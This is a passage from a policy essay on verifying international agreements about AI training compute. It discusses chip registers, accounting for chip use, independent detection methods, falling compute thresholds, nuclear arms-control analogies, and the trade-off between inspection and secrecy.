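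Even a perfect power meter would show only how heavily a site was being used. If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment drew 1.5 kilowatts, 500,000 busy chips would need 750 megawatts. They might need nearly as much to answer customers' questions as to train a model. Epoch AI notes that the sites it tracks may be used for experiments, training or serving customers. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how five leading developers divide their computing power among these uses, but the estimates are for whole companies and are not observations of particular runs.

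### Accounting for what the chips do

A missile in a silo has one use, but the same AI chips may serve customers in the morning and train a model at night. Daley adds that a single cluster may also do intelligence analysis or military work. An inspector who wants to rule out an undeclared training run therefore has to ask about all the chips' other work.

Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which the operator records what its chips did, monitors check a sample of the records, and the operator shows that the computing time left unaccounted for is too little for a prohibited run. The method must be very accurate at large sites. If an operator of 500,000 chips could account for 95% of their work, the remaining 5% would equal the work of 25,000 chips, which could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations in 30 days, more than twice the European threshold. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same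 5% would come to only about 5 × 10^23 operations.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the whole problem in a way that matches correctness and completeness. Monitors have to confirm that declared work was what the operator said it was and that it followed the rules. They also have to confirm that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check:

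- security features built into the chips
- devices that examine the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence.

Satellite images are only a supplement, because they are less robust.

Using several methods helps a lot if they are independent. If each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, all six would miss it with a probability of 0.7^6, or about 12%. But the three technical methods need years of development, and determined governments could probably defeat current versions. On the same assumption, the three that rely on people would together miss the violation 34% of the time. These three may also fail together, because a government that used a small, loyal team would have fewer potential whistleblowers, fewer people to interview and fewer leaks for foreign spies to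 pick up.

Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic because inspectors can often make up for immature technology by getting closer to the machines. But inspectors who get closer would also see more secrets, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman described. Managed access might protect those secrets less well than it does at chemical plants, because an inspector may be unable to check a training run without learning how the company trains its models.

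### Software copies and moving thresholds

A register of chips also gives little information about the models that already exist. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A country can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a file the way it can show inspectors a dismantled missile. For this reason, an agreement that relied on counting models would fail, and a notice has to come before training ends, while there is still only a plan to discuss.

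Computing power is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do, because developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 1.2 × 10^25 in four years, which 10,000 H100 chips could supply in five weeks. At the high end, the requirement would fall that far in little more than a year. The threshold would have to fall just as quickly, and the register would have to cover ever smaller sites.

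START I's fixed warhead numbers caused a milder version of this problem, since they were sometimes wrong but didn't change from year to year. For AI, the ability that developers can get from a given number of chips keeps growing, and nobody knows exactly how much it is. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it more time to work on each question. This requires no new training run, so it would not trigger a notice.

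McNamara raises broader doubts about nuclear comparisons. Governments built and guarded nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI and may put profit before safety. AI is easier to copy once developed, and it affects so much of society that governments will struggle to agree on which dangers matter most. But he thinks governments could track chips somewhat as they track uranium and plutonium, and that rivals could still agree to reduce particular risks.

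Fujimoto and Benz defend nuclear arms control as a "satisfactory template" for military AI, mainly because it has the longest record of hostile powers agreeing on ways to check each other. But they list much the same differences and add that AI changes faster than negotiators can work. They also point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, while no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will be harmful.

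The two papers disagree less than their tone suggests. The doubts they raise are strongest for agreements about what models can do or who may have them, and weakest for agreements about large sites full of chips. A notice or a register needs only information about those sites. It would show inspectors where to look, but it would not measure the danger.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

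Daley argues that better monitoring can leave less room for agreement, because the software that detects a hidden run can also extract other information from the same data. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, how reliable its machines are, or how quickly its country could expand computing in a crisis. The other side can also store the data and analyze it years later with better tools.

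Suppose an operator sends monthly totals of its chip use, which give the other side a 50% chance of detecting a hidden training run, and both sides accept this. New software then raises the chance to 70%, but it can also reconstruct the laboratory's research schedule. The operator responds by sending totals only once a year, and the chance falls to 40%, lower than before the new software. Politicians who dislike the agreement can point to the remaining doubt and demand more access, which makes the operator even more cautious.

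Daley's argument is plausible, but it applies best to monitoring data that can be used to answer many questions, such as detailed records of chip use. The sensor used under the 1987 treaty, which Fujimoto and Benz describe as a neutron detector, distinguished banned from permitted missiles. It made agreement easier because it revealed little else.

By the same logic, he proposes monitoring systems that separate the finding on compliance from all other information and let the inspected side check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks of that other information in six limited tasks, but he concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. The approach also could not limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

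Daley therefore recommends joint testing before governments settle their negotiating positions. Scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system for the nuclear test ban. AI changes too quickly for that, so he suggests short trials that participants repeat and revise, perhaps beginning with separate national exercises. Companies could run the first trials at a single data center, while outsiders try to learn as much as they can from the monitoring data. The trial inspections at chemical plants served much the same purpose.
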